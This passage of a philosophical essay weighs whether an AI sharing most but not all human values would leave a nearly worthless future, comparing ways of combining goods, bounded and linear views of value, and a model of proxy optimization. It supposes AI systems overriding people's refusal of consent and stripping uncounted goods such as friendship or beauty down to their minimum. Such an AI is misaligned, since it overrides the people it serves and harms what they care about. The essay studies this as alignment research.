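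Even if every intelligent machine were conscious, most of the value could still be missing. One conscious mind might plan the work of a galaxy of simple, unconscious machines, leaving a single subject where there could have been trillions. The experiences might also be unpleasant, and a future in which many machines suffered would be worse than one with no conscious beings.

### Feelings with nothing behind them

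In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. Electrodes attached to their brains would make them believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

The mind in *Value is Fragile* that enjoys love and discovery when neither is real has turned itself into such a machine. An AI might prefer this arrangement because the feeling of curing a disease is easier to produce than a cure. Yudkowsky adds that the mind's life would be repetitive, though every experience would falsely feel astonishingly new. Losing one value could therefore lead to losing another.

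A hedonist would again find nothing missing. For a preference theorist, the answer depends on what the mind wants. Someone who wants to help a friend wants the friend to be better off, so in the machine her wish goes unfulfilled even though she never finds out. But a mind that wanted only the feeling of helping gets what it wanted. For a list theorist, nearly every good except pleasure is lost, since there is no friend, discovery or novel.

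Much of this loss comes from being alone in the machine. If ten thousand people shared one simulation and could meet in it, their friendships would be real, and so would the theorems they proved and the chess matches they won. They would lose contact with the physical world and, if nobody told them they were in a simulation, they would be badly wrong about their own situation. A list theorist could still think that most of them led good lives.

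People's reluctance to enter the machine may also have little to do with caring about reality. They may worry that it will break down, or prefer the life they know. If they learned that their whole lives had taken place in such a machine, and that they would never see their families again if they left, many people who would refuse to plug in would hesitate to unplug. Even if they care about reality, they also care about the life they already have.

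### How the losses compare

| What the AI lacks | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boredom:** minds relive one best evening | No loss, perhaps a gain | Near-total for people who want variety; none for minds that want only the evening | Large, as growth and new achievements stop; identical but varied lives could still go well |
| **Respect for consent:** people live happily under an arrangement they refused | No loss if they really are happier | Large at first; later depends on whether their old wants still count | Partial, as autonomy goes but much else can remain |
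| **Concern for experience:** machines create and discover, but nobody is conscious | Total | Total if only conscious beings' wants count | Near-total on most lists |
| **Contact with reality:** minds have wonderful feelings about things that never happened | No loss | Near-total for those who want the real thing; none for those who want only the feeling | Near-total for a mind alone in a machine; much smaller in a shared simulation |

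Only the loss of experience comes close to ruining the future on all three theories, though a preference theorist might disagree. A hedonist can accept the other three omissions without regret. Yudkowsky's examples of boredom and contact with reality therefore depend on rejecting hedonism, which most people are willing to do, and also on judging that pleasure alone is worth very little.

An AI that lacked just one of these values would still have the others. If it respected consent, it wouldn't make living people repeat an evening for ever or put them into an experience machine unless they agreed. Respect for consent might therefore protect people from the effects of lacking several of the other values. It would do much less for minds the AI had yet to create, because the AI could design them to agree to anything. Over the whole future, those minds could vastly outnumber everyone alive today.

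## Do the parts of a good future add up, or does each depend on the others?

Suppose an AI gives people happiness, freedom and friendship but almost no variety. If we score the future from 0 to 1 on each of these goods and count all four equally, it gets 1, 1, 1 and 0.01. It might be a good future with something missing, or it might be nearly worthless, depending on how the four scores combine. (A hedonist can skip the question, since only happiness counts and it already stands at 1.)

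The simplest method is to average the scores, which gives 0.75. A missing good then lowers the total only by its own share. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 0.32. Multiplying the scores without taking the root gives 0.01. Taking the minimum, which makes a future only as good as its worst feature, also gives 0.01.

The product and the minimum agree here only because the other three scores are perfect. They give very different answers for a future that is middling in every way:

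| Rule | Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 | Scores of 0.5 on all four |
|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| **Product** | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| **Minimum** | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Economists have a formula that includes all of these rules except the product. They use it to describe, for example, how easily a factory can replace workers with machines, and call it the constant-elasticity formula:

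(Σ *w* *x*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *x* is the score for a good, *w* is its weight (0.25 for each of the four), and Σ means adding up the results for all the goods. The number *ρ* sets how well one good can make up for a shortage of another. At *ρ* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. At *ρ* = 0.5, we take the square roots of the scores (1, 1, 1 and 0.1), average them to get 0.775, and square that to get 0.60. As *ρ* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 0.32. At *ρ* = −1 it is 0.04, and as *ρ* falls further it approaches the minimum. No value of *ρ* gives the plain product, which is the geometric mean raised to the fourth power.

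If the AI provides no variety at all, the future is worth 0.56 at *ρ* = 0.5, but only 0.06 at *ρ* = 0.1, and nothing at 0 or below. One missing good can therefore ruin a future even under a rule less severe than the plain product, if the other goods are poor substitutes for it.

If four perfect scores make the best feasible future, the choice of rule affects which gambles with extinction are worth taking. Someone who values the future with almost no variety at 0.75 would not swap it for a 70 per cent chance of the best future and a 30 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who values it at 0.01 would swap it for a 2 per cent chance of the best future and a 98 per cent chance of extinction.

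People can also test their own views, without scoring anything, by comparing two coin flips that decide the future. With the first, people get both happiness and freedom on heads and neither on tails. With the second, they get only happiness on heads and only freedom on tails. If the two goods add up, the flips are equally good, because each offers an even chance of each good. If either good is worthless without the other, the first flip is better, because the second can't produce anything of value.

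### A future with five factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the value of the future is more like a product of its parts than a sum. In their Forethought essay, they suggest that a future full of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, as could one full of happy engineered drones of many kinds. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

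With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the alternatives scores only 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above 0.48. Forethought treats 0.48 as the best feasible future in this model, so a mostly-great future would need to score about half that, 0.24, which only about 1.5 per cent of futures do.

The average is so low because each extra factor halves it. With two factors, we can picture the value of the future as the area of a rectangle inside a square with sides of length 1. The rectangle is on average half as wide and half as tall as the square, and because its width and height are independent, its average area is a quarter. With a third factor, the rectangle becomes a box that fills an eighth of a cube on average. With *N* factors, the average is 2^−*N*, or 1/32 for five factors.

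If a future's value is the product of several factors, it can do well on nearly all of them and still score badly. Forethought gives the example of six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the factor at 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

This example is much closer to partial overlap than the toy model's average is, because the model leaves all five factors to chance, whereas an AI with most human values would presumably push most of them close to 1. If it got four exactly right, the future's value would equal the fifth factor, which is 0.5 on average if left to chance. To conclude that the future would be nearly worthless, we also need a reason to expect the neglected factor to end up near zero. Yudkowsky's premise that a capable agent produces only what it values, or what helps it get what it values, would provide one,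 but the toy model does not.

The model also assumes that the factors are independent. Suppose a safe needs five keys, and five people each carry one and independently forget it half the time. They can open the safe one time in 32. If one equally forgetful person carries all five keys together, that person can open it half the time, although each key is present no more often than before.

MacAskill makes a similar point about the toy model in *How to make the future better*. If the five factors are perfectly correlated, they all equal the same number *x* between 0 and 1, and the future is worth *x*^5. It is worth 0.59 when *x* = 0.9 and 0.03 when *x* = 0.5. The average over all values of *x* is 1/6, more than five times the average for independent factors, even though each factor still averages 0.5.

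MacAskill concludes that one decision-maker could be better than many, even if that decision-maker did somewhat worse on each factor. He is wary of this argument because centralized power has a terrible record. The argument also gives little reassurance about an AI that shares only some human values. Correlation helps if an AI's values tend to be right or wrong together, but a mind with every human value except boredom has just one value wrong.

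### Wholes that are worth more than their parts

Forethought also supports the product model with an everyday example. Someone might have good relationships, plenty of money and work they enjoy, but suffer from chronic pain or severe depression. Their life would be excellent without that one problem, yet their current wellbeing may be much closer to a typical person's than to what it would be if the problem were gone.

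This suggests that a simple average can be too high. But a typical life is far from worthless, so the example fits a moderate value of *ρ* better than a plain product. A bad back also makes it hard to enjoy a friend's company or concentrate on work, so part of the loss may come from lower scores on friendship and achievement rather than from how the scores combine. And pain is bad in itself, so a sum could account for a ruined life by giving pain a large negative score.

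G. E. Moore offers a more general argument in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*. He thinks a whole can be worth far more, or far less, than the sum of what its parts are worth alone, and he calls such wholes organic unities. His example is a person who is aware of something beautiful. This awareness is very valuable, Moore says, while a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value or none. Adding the value of being conscious can't explain the difference, because being conscious of something, such as a car park, is often worth very little, so the great value must belong to the combination.

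This is a reason to think that a future shaped by an AI without concern for experience would lose far more than one valuable thing. Its cities, with no one to experience them, would lack consciousness and also all the value that consciousness and beauty have together.

How bad this kind of loss can get depends on whether the remaining parts keep their value. In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguishes two accounts. On Moore's account, each part keeps the value it has alone, and the whole has some extra value of its own. On the other, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, a part's value can change when it joins a whole, so the whole needs no extra value.

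Most people think pleasure at another person's suffering is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains that Moore's approach treats the pleasure as good but its combination with the suffering as bad enough to outweigh that good. Someone who thinks a part's value can change with its context might say that this pleasure isn't good at all.

Suppose happiness and freedom are worth 0.1 each on their own, and having both adds another 0.8. An AI that provides happiness without freedom then produces a future with 10 per cent of the full value. If each is worth 0.4 alone and the combination adds only 0.2, the AI keeps 40 per cent. Moore's principle is consistent with both sets of numbers. We therefore can't assume that losing a value removes only what it is worth alone, but the principle doesn't determine how much more is lost. If the value of happiness depends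 on freedom, as it could on Korsgaard's account, happiness without freedom could be worth nothing.

On some theories of wellbeing, the parts of a good life depend on each other. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) discusses views, defended by philosophers including Derek Parfit and Susan Wolf, on which what is good for a person is a whole that combines pleasure with an objective good such as knowledge, rather than either one alone. If neither part is worth anything by itself, a scientist gains nothing from discoveries she takes no pleasure in, or from enjoying discoveries that are false. An AI that provided only pleasure or only knowledge, in any amount, would then produce lives with no value for the people living them.

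### Why the parts might simply add up

Many goods seem to keep their worth when another disappears. A woman who goes deaf may lose the music she loved, but her marriage and garden don't become worthless. If she compared her life with the best she could have had, she would probably think she had lost something important but kept a great deal. A future without music might be similar.

Addition is also a natural way to value stretches of time. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) describes the simplest view, that a whole life is worth the sum of the values of its days. If so, an AI that gives the composer her best evening over and over gives her the best possible life, as long as no other evening would be better. Someone who thinks this life is missing something must hold either that the later evenings are worth less or that the value of a life depends on how its days fit together.

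The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, argues that apparent exceptions to addition come from an incomplete list of goods. He likes riding his bike and he likes listening to music, but he doesn't like doing both at once, because he also cares about concentrating on what he is doing. Once concentration is counted as a good, the values add up. Kant is said to have thought that happiness is good in virtuous people but bad in vicious ones. Schwarz suggests that this view includes a further value, people getting what they deserve.

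Schwarz thinks we should keep adding to the list or refining it until swapping one item for another always changes the total in the same direction, whatever else is present. Given some technical assumptions, we can then assign numbers to the items so that they add up. One of these assumptions may fail if the possible values have gaps between them, as they might if the happiness of good people always mattered more than that of bad people.

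This defence of addition does little to rule out value fragility. Schwarz accepts that his view is compatible with any ranking of complete futures. Someone who thinks happiness is nearly worthless without freedom can count "happiness together with freedom" as a separate good and give it most of the weight. The values then add up, but an AI that leaves out freedom would still produce a nearly worthless future.

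In *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020), Campbell Brown reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He shows that many supposed counterexamples to addition count the same thing twice. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, because each includes the weaker claim that she is virtuous or happy. We can avoid the double counting by starting with "she is virtuous" and adding only "if she is virtuous, she is happy". Kant's view is then compatible with adding up the values of the parts.

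Brown thinks that whether the values of parts add up is a substantial question only when the parts can exist on their own, as a bicycle pedal can exist without a bicycle. Freedom can't exist without somebody who is free, so we have some choice about how to divide a life into goods. But whole lives can exist on their own, so it is a substantial question whether two happy lives are worth twice as much as one. The answer matters a great deal if an AI makes billions of copies of the same life.

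MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have proposed an answer, which MacAskill explains in *The Saturation View*. In their proposal, the value of a life depends on how good it is for the person living it and on how many similar lives already exist, with near-duplicates adding less and less. The first composer's perfect evening could then be worth a great deal and the billionth almost nothing. On this view, an AI that didn't value variety would waste most of its resources, but the first few lives it created would keep their value.

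### Problems with the product

Every factor in Forethought's toy model lies between 0 and 1, so no future can score below 0, however much suffering it contains. Allowing negative factors doesn't solve the problem. A future that scored −0.5 for both happiness and freedom would get a total of +0.25, even though it was bad in both respects. If people were utterly miserable but free, with happiness at −1 and freedom at 1, cutting their freedom to 0.01 would raise the total from −1 to −0.01. It would be odd to conclude that taking away miserable people's freedom improves their world.

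A more sensible model might multiply the goods together and then subtract the suffering. This would allow futures worse than extinction, which the original model rules out.

The number of factors is also somewhat arbitrary. Health could be one factor, or physical and mental health could be two. The average future is worth about 0.03 with five factors, about 0.001 with ten, and about one in a million with twenty, even though the world being described is the same. A fair reply is that splitting a factor in two should also change how likely each half is to score well. But then the model's results depend on those likelihoods, and nobody has good evidence about them.

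The geometric mean is much less sensitive than the product to the length of the list. If we use it in the toy model, the average future is worth 0.40 with five factors, and it never falls below 0.37 however many we add. But each factor matters less as the list grows. One factor at 0.01 brings the total down to 0.32 if there are four factors, but only to 0.79 if there are twenty. Only a factor of exactly zero still reduces the total to zero. With either rule, the effect of one missing value depends on choices that the model's users must make.

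The loss is also smaller if a factor can't fall all the way to zero. Suppose the factor for variety runs from 0.4 to 1. An AI that ignores variety but gets everything else right then produces a future worth 0.4. Floors protect well against one omission but not against many. If all five factors have a floor of 0.4 and an AI ignores all five, the future is worth about 0.01.

How much value is left when a good is missing probably depends on which good it is. On most theories of wellbeing, a future without consciousness has little or no value, whereas a future in which the AI overrode people's wishes could still contain a lot of what matters. One rule that fits both judgements scores each good from 0 to 1 and multiplies the score for consciousness by the average of the other scores. If the other goods are friendship, freedom and variety, a future with no variety but perfect scores on everything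 else is worth 0.67, while one with a score of 0.01 for consciousness and perfect scores on everything else is worth only 0.01. If human values combine in roughly this way, Yudkowsky is right that an AI that doesn't care about experience would produce a nearly worthless future, but wrong that an AI that never gets bored would do so.

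## How does the loss depend on the way value grows with resources?

An AI could create a civilization that has everything people value, but on a very small scale. Suppose it gives such a civilization a millionth of the resources it can reach and turns the rest into paperclips. (Whether an AI that cared only slightly about people would give them even this much is a separate question.) Forethought estimates that a civilization starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, so the good civilization would get 20,000 of them.

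On a linear view, the value a civilization can achieve grows in proportion to its resources, so this future is worth 0.000001. On a bounded view, value levels off below a ceiling. A simple formula with this shape is:

*V* = *R*/(*R* + *K*)

Here *R* is the amount of resources that go to good ends, and *K* is the amount needed to get halfway to the ceiling. If *K* is one galaxy, the future is worth 20,000/20,001, or 0.99995. Two people who agree about everything that makes a civilization good could still assign this future values that differ by a factor of nearly a million.

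The AI might also leave out something vital, such as consciousness, so that the civilization has no value. We can add the civilization's quality to the formula by multiplying *R* by a number *q* between 0 and 1. More resources can't make up for this omission as they can for dilution, because if *q* is 0, the future is worth nothing on either view, even if the AI gives the civilization all 20 billion galaxies.

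Many omissions would still leave some value. If the civilization fills every galaxy but produces only a thousandth of the value it could, the future is worth 0.001 on the linear view and more than 0.9999999 on the bounded one. With *K* at one galaxy, *q* would have to fall to about one in 20 billion for the bounded value to drop to a half. But the bounded figures assume that we add up all the good in the universe before applying the ceiling. Someone who cares more about how good a civilization is than about how much good it contains might instead multiply the final score by *q*, which would make the future worth about 0.001 on the bounded view too.

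On a bounded view, the loss also depends on whether the AI makes the same mistake everywhere. If it left out consciousness in all but one galaxy in a million, the 20,000 galaxies with consciousness could still bring the future close to the ceiling. An omission is most dangerous when one AI controls everything and repeats its mistake in every galaxy.

### When value has no ceiling

The best-known linear view is the total view, which evaluates populations by the total well-being they contain (*Population Ethics*). On this view, twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth of the best feasible future.

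Value could also grow faster than resources, but anyone who believed this would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. Forethought sets this view aside as very implausible. Value could instead grow more and more slowly without ever reaching a ceiling. Forethought sets this view aside too, because it shares most of the problems of linear and bounded views.

On a linear view, an AI must use most of the resources within reach, and use them in the right way, to produce a mostly-great future. People who hold linear views disagree about what the right way is. On a critical-level view, for example, a life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some positive level. Suppose this level is 5, and an AI creates a trillion lives with a well-being of 4. On the total view it has added 4 trillion units of value, but on the critical-level view it has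 subtracted 1 trillion. An AI could share every other human value and still produce a future worse than extinction because it got this level wrong.

Impatience could also cause a very large loss. An AI that cared 2 per cent less about each successive year would give a year a thousand years from now about one six-hundred-millionth of the weight it gave the present year. In a few centuries, it might use up resources that a patient civilization could have made last for billions of years.

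### How much better the best use of a galaxy might be

Forethought also has a more general reason for thinking that linear views are fussy. It suspects that the value produced per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution across different uses, with a few uses enormously better than almost all the others. Wealth has fat tails, so the richest person in a town may well be a thousand times as rich as the average, whereas height has thin tails, and the tallest adult is never ten times as tall as the average.

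If a linear view is right, some arrangement of matter probably produces more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a very long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If an AI filled the universe with an arrangement a thousandth as efficient, the future would be a thousandth as valuable as the best one, even if everyone in it was delighted to be alive.

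This fits badly with Yudkowsky's horror of repetition. On a linear view, the billionth copy of the best arrangement is worth as much as the first. Each copy could contain a lot of variety, perhaps a whole planet's worth, but making the copies different would only reduce the total. Anyone who thinks a billion identical planets would be a waste must therefore reject linear views, at least on that scale.

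Forethought supports its suspicion with examples of other fat-tailed distributions, including city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes. It also quotes Bertrand Russell as saying he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Forethought suspects he was exaggerating. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

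None of this is strong evidence about what a galaxy could contain. Cities and fortunes grow partly because they are already large, and no similar process obviously determines how good an experience is. The survey asked people how intense their experiences were, and an experience's intensity may differ from its value.

Forethought adds that anyone who is unsure whether the tail is fat should expect a fat-tailed distribution on average. Suppose the chance that a random use of resources is more than *x* times as good as a typical one is *e*^(−*x*) if the tail is thin and 1/*x* if it is fat. For *x* = 100, that chance is practically zero with a thin tail and 1 in 100 with a fat one. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the tail is fat should therefore put the overall chance at about 1 in 1,000. This reasoning is correct, but the tail in this example still has a 90 per cent chance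 of being thin.

The argument also doesn't apply directly to an AI that shares most human values. Forethought calls a view fussy if, on that view, mostly-great futures would be very unlikely (perhaps less than a 1 per cent chance) if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. An AI with most human values would be trying to achieve something close to what people want, so its choices would not be like random draws from everything it could do. With a fat tail, its mistakes would lose a lot of value only if the arrangements it chose were much worse than the best one.

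### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

On linear views, a common-sense utopia in one solar system is barely better than extinction. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to think that value has a ceiling. The most natural version of this view puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. Forethought argues that in practice this version is almost the same as a linear view. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, so it very likely contains a vast number of alien civilizations. Humanity can therefore change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

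Suppose the rest of the universe already contains a million billion galaxies' worth of good civilization, and the universe's total value follows the formula above, with *K* at one galaxy. A civilization from Earth that used 10 billion galaxies well would then add 50.0005 per cent of the value it would add by using 20 billion, which is almost exactly the 50 per cent it would add on a linear view.

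*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows a similar result for a wide range of theories on which the value of a population is not just a sum over its members. If there is a large enough population that our choices can't affect, these theories have nearly the same implications as some theory that does add up value. On the average view, for example, only average well-being matters. If 1,000 people have a well-being of 5, adding 1,000 people at 8 raises the average to 6.5, and adding another 1,000 raises it only to 7. If a billion people have a well-being of 5, each additional 1,000 people at 8 raise the average by almost the same amount, about 0.000003.

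In the larger population, adding people is good if their well-being is above 5 and bad if it is below 5. The average view becomes a critical-level view in which the critical level is everyone else's average well-being. Someone who holds it would need to know how happy the aliens were to judge an AI that filled our galaxies with moderately happy minds.

This reasoning depends on there being enough lives elsewhere. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* argues that there may well be, but if civilizations are extremely rare, a ceiling on the value of the universe could substantially change how we judge the future an AI would produce.

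### A ceiling on what humanity adds

A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, whatever the rest of the universe contains. If it is also low enough for a civilization to get close to it with the resources in reach, a small share of the universe can be almost as good as all of it. Otherwise, value would again grow almost linearly with resources.

Views of this kind can lead to strange choices. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. A cautious plan adds 10 in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. A bold plan adds 21 if the rest is worth 0 but only 1 if it is worth 10, for a total of 21 or 11. An even chance of 11 or 21 is better than an even chance of 10 or 20. But if we apply the formula only to what each plan adds, with *K* at 10, the cautious plan ranks higher, scoring 0.5 against an average of 0.38 for the bold one. Philosophers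 call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and Forethought regards it as a major problem.

Such a view must also specify how to combine good and bad things. Under separate aggregation, we add up the good things and apply the ceiling, add up the bad things and apply a floor, and then combine the two scores. Under joint aggregation, we first subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling or floor to the result.

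Forethought compares a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. If *K* is 1 unit, the mixed future is worth 0.41 (0.91 − 0.5) under separate aggregation, and the purely good one is worth 0.83. Under joint aggregation, the mixed future has 9 units of net good and is worth 0.9, which is more than the purely good future's 0.83.

Forethought thinks separate aggregation is more natural, but it makes tiny amounts of suffering extremely important. Suppose a utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, and an equally large dystopia gets halfway to the floor. If a civilization spreads to all 10^22 stars within reach and life is wonderful around every star except one, where it is terrible, the future scores just under 0.5, which is too low to count as even mostly great. One part in 10^22 of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400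 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

If there is no limit to how much value bad things can subtract, even less suffering could spoil the future. Raising *K* allows a future to contain more bad and still count as mostly great. But *K* would have to be at least about 200 million galaxies for a future to count as mostly great when 1 per cent of its resources go to bad ends. A utopia in one solar system would then be worth practically nothing, and an upper limit on value was attractive in the first place because it avoided that conclusion.

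Under joint aggregation, the bad parts of a future reduce its value much less. A future that is 60 per cent good and 40 per cent equally bad would still be close to the ceiling, because the good left after subtracting the bad would amount to billions of galaxies' worth. But tiny changes can then matter too much. A future with a million galaxies full of misery and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out would be no better than extinction. If one small utopia is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, adding it would make that future mostly-great.

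A variable-value theory, which depends on both average well-being and population size, could avoid this problem. One version multiplies the average by a number that rises with population size but levels off. In the finely balanced future, another utopia would hardly change the average or the population size, so the score would stay close to zero. But the theory would still have to exclude the aliens, or it would become nearly linear, like the average view.

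The table compares five futures, with *K* at one galaxy and equal weight for good and bad:

| Future | Linear view | Bounded, separate | Bounded, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully good civilization on a millionth of the resources, paperclips elsewhere** | 0.000001 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| **All resources used, at a thousandth of the best efficiency** | 0.001 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| **A vital value missing everywhere** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
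| **Fully good except for one galaxy of misery** | Almost 1 | About 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| **60 per cent good, 40 per cent equally bad** | 0.2 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

Forethought concludes that easygoing views are a small and rather implausible part of the range. It counts separate aggregation as fussy because a future spread over billions of galaxies would probably contain at least a little suffering. But the future in which an AI gives people a millionth of the universe rates well under either kind of aggregation, because paperclips are neither good nor bad. It would rate much worse under separate aggregation if the paperclip factories contained minds that suffered.

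Every option has a hard-to-accept implication, and people may reasonably disagree about which is worst. Someone might rather accept the problems of joint aggregation than believe that a wonderful civilization around one star is nearly worthless. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes another easygoing attitude, which is to want only one's own "neck of the woods" to go well and the rest of the future to avoid anything repugnant. He thinks the essays make positions like this less tenable than they first appear, but not "totally doomed".

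### Being unsure which view is right

Someone who can't decide between these views might average a future's scores across them. Forethought imagines a person who gives equal weight to an unbounded view, a view with a ceiling and a floor, and a view with only a ceiling. A common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the other two, so its average is 0.53.

Averaging in this way assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view, which Forethought thinks is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. Keeping its score at 1 would give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its earlier weight in decisions about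 anything of a fixed size, such as saving a city. It would be absurd for the view to become almost irrelevant to those decisions just because it implied that more was at stake.

We could instead assume that the linear and bounded views agree about the value of the first few good lives and disagree only about the value of larger numbers. With *K* at one galaxy, the best feasible future is then worth 20 billion times as much on the linear view as on the bounded one. Someone 99 per cent confident in the bounded view would still value the AI's one-millionth share at only about a millionth of the best future, because the linear view would dominate the average even with a weight of 1 per cent. If they instead scaled both views from 0 to 1, the same future would score 0.99.

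Forethought compares a safe option with an ambitious one to show how much the choice between them depends on the way we put different views on a common scale. The safe option offers a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia (a near-best future) and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option offers a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The safe option is far better if we fix the scales at extinction and the best future, but only slightly better if we make the typical spread of values equal on all the views. The ambitious option is much better if we set the scales using judgements that pairs of views share, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is.

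Forethought tentatively concludes that unbounded views should have more influence than bounded ones, at least in choices among futures better than extinction. It also mentions a possible reply. Before we knew what the universe was like, supporters of unbounded views would have wanted most of their influence in possible worlds where people could create far more value than we can, perhaps infinite value, and they might have given up most of their influence over a world like ours to get it.

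Carl Shulman, in a comment on the essay, objects to a different part of the argument, saying that if the value of the future is a product of many factors, fixing a few still leaves the rest wrong. He thinks far more value is at stake in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining would lead people to get most things right anyway, so preventing a catastrophe there could matter more than improving a very fragile future. His argument is persuasive if futures go well because people come to recognize what is best, but weaker if they count as going well only because an easygoing moral view is true, since we would then be comparing percentages from different moral views as if they were on one scale.

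A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepts that the best futures are a narrow target but doubts that we should aim for them. Forethought compares the search for a near-best future to sailing to an island. This reader would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably moves towards better futures even if it never reaches a near-best one. On this view, an AI whose future scored 0.001 might still be worth having if the likely alternatives were worse.

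### Views that focus on suffering

Some people think preventing suffering matters much more than creating good things. Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, argues that we should give priority to those who are, or will be, in extreme suffering. The strictest such view is negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. A bounded view comes close to it if we set no limit on how bad suffering can be and lower the limit on the value of good things towards zero.

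A strict negative utilitarian would consider a universe of paperclips as good as any future could be, because paperclips don't suffer. Forethought's scale doesn't work on this view, because no future would be better than a painless extinction, which leaves no gap between 0 and 1 to measure.

Classical utilitarians, who count happiness as well as suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians. Yet Carlsmith points out that if each group could optimize the universe as hard as possible, the classical utilitarians would pursue bliss and the negative utilitarians would pursue nothingness. The classical utilitarians would see an empty universe as an immense loss, while the negative utilitarians could accept a universe of bliss as long as nobody in it suffered.

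## When does pursuing an incomplete goal destroy what it leaves out?

If the value of a future is the product of the values of its parts, a part the AI doesn't care about ruins the whole only if its value ends up close to zero. An AI that didn't value friendship might still leave people free to make friends, or it might take the time, space and energy that friendships need and use them for something it did value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who described the service that ranks posts by revenue and engagement, built a mathematical model of when an AI would take those resources and how much harm that would do.

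### A limited budget and an incomplete list

In the model, the world has *L* attributes, such as happiness, beauty and friendship, and people want more of every one. Increasing any attribute uses limited resources, so the attributes can't all be high at once. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The AI's goal is a subset proxy that counts only *J* of the *L* attributes (*J* < *L*). The AI raises its proxy score as far as the resources allow, and people know nothing else about how it will behave.

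The ranking service counts only two of the four attributes its designers care about. Its value to them is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The best possible ranking scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. A service that maximizes revenue plus engagement quality scores about 7.1 on each of those and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total rose, levelled off and then fell. This happened whichever two attributes the service counted.

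### Why uncounted goods fall to their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its minimum. Suppose the AI had settled on a state in which friendship, which the proxy leaves out, was still above its minimum. The AI could reduce friendship slightly and use the freed resources to increase happiness, which the proxy includes. This would raise its proxy score, so the original state can't have been the best the AI could do. The same reasoning applies to any other good the proxy leaves out.

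Neth gives an example that shows how bad these trades can become. People care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and the budget is:

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each extra unit of either good therefore costs twice as much as the one before. The AI counts only happiness. The table shows how much happiness it can reach as it gives up more and more beauty:

| Beauty | Happiness | Value if the goods add up | Value if they multiply |
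|---|---|---|---|
| **3.32** | 3.32 | 6.64 | 11.0 |
| **3** | 3.58 | 6.58 | 10.8 |
| **2** | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **1** | 4.17 | 5.17 | 4.2 |
| **0** | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0 |

The top row is the best feasible state by either measure. A small step away from it does little harm, because the AI gains nearly as much happiness as it gives up in beauty. In the last step, it gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. Nobody who cared about both would accept that exchange, but an AI that counts only happiness will. The final state keeps 64 per cent of the best feasible value if value is the sum of the two goods, and none of it if value is their product. We can therefore tell from the theorem what happens to beauty, but not how much of the future's value is lost with it.

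Neth points out that the theorem also covers some correlated proxies. It requires the proxy to rise with whatever the AI counts, but people don't have to value that thing. Someone who cares only about health might count steps, because people who walk more tend to be healthier. If they tried to take as many steps as possible, they would start to give up sleep and then meals. Health isn't counted, and maintaining it takes time that could go into walking, so steps and health stop rising together once someone pursues steps hard enough.

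The theorem doesn't specify how long an AI would take to reach the final state. It might take a week or a billion years, and people might benefit from the AI for most of that time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that the final state may not be bad.

### When the damage has no limit

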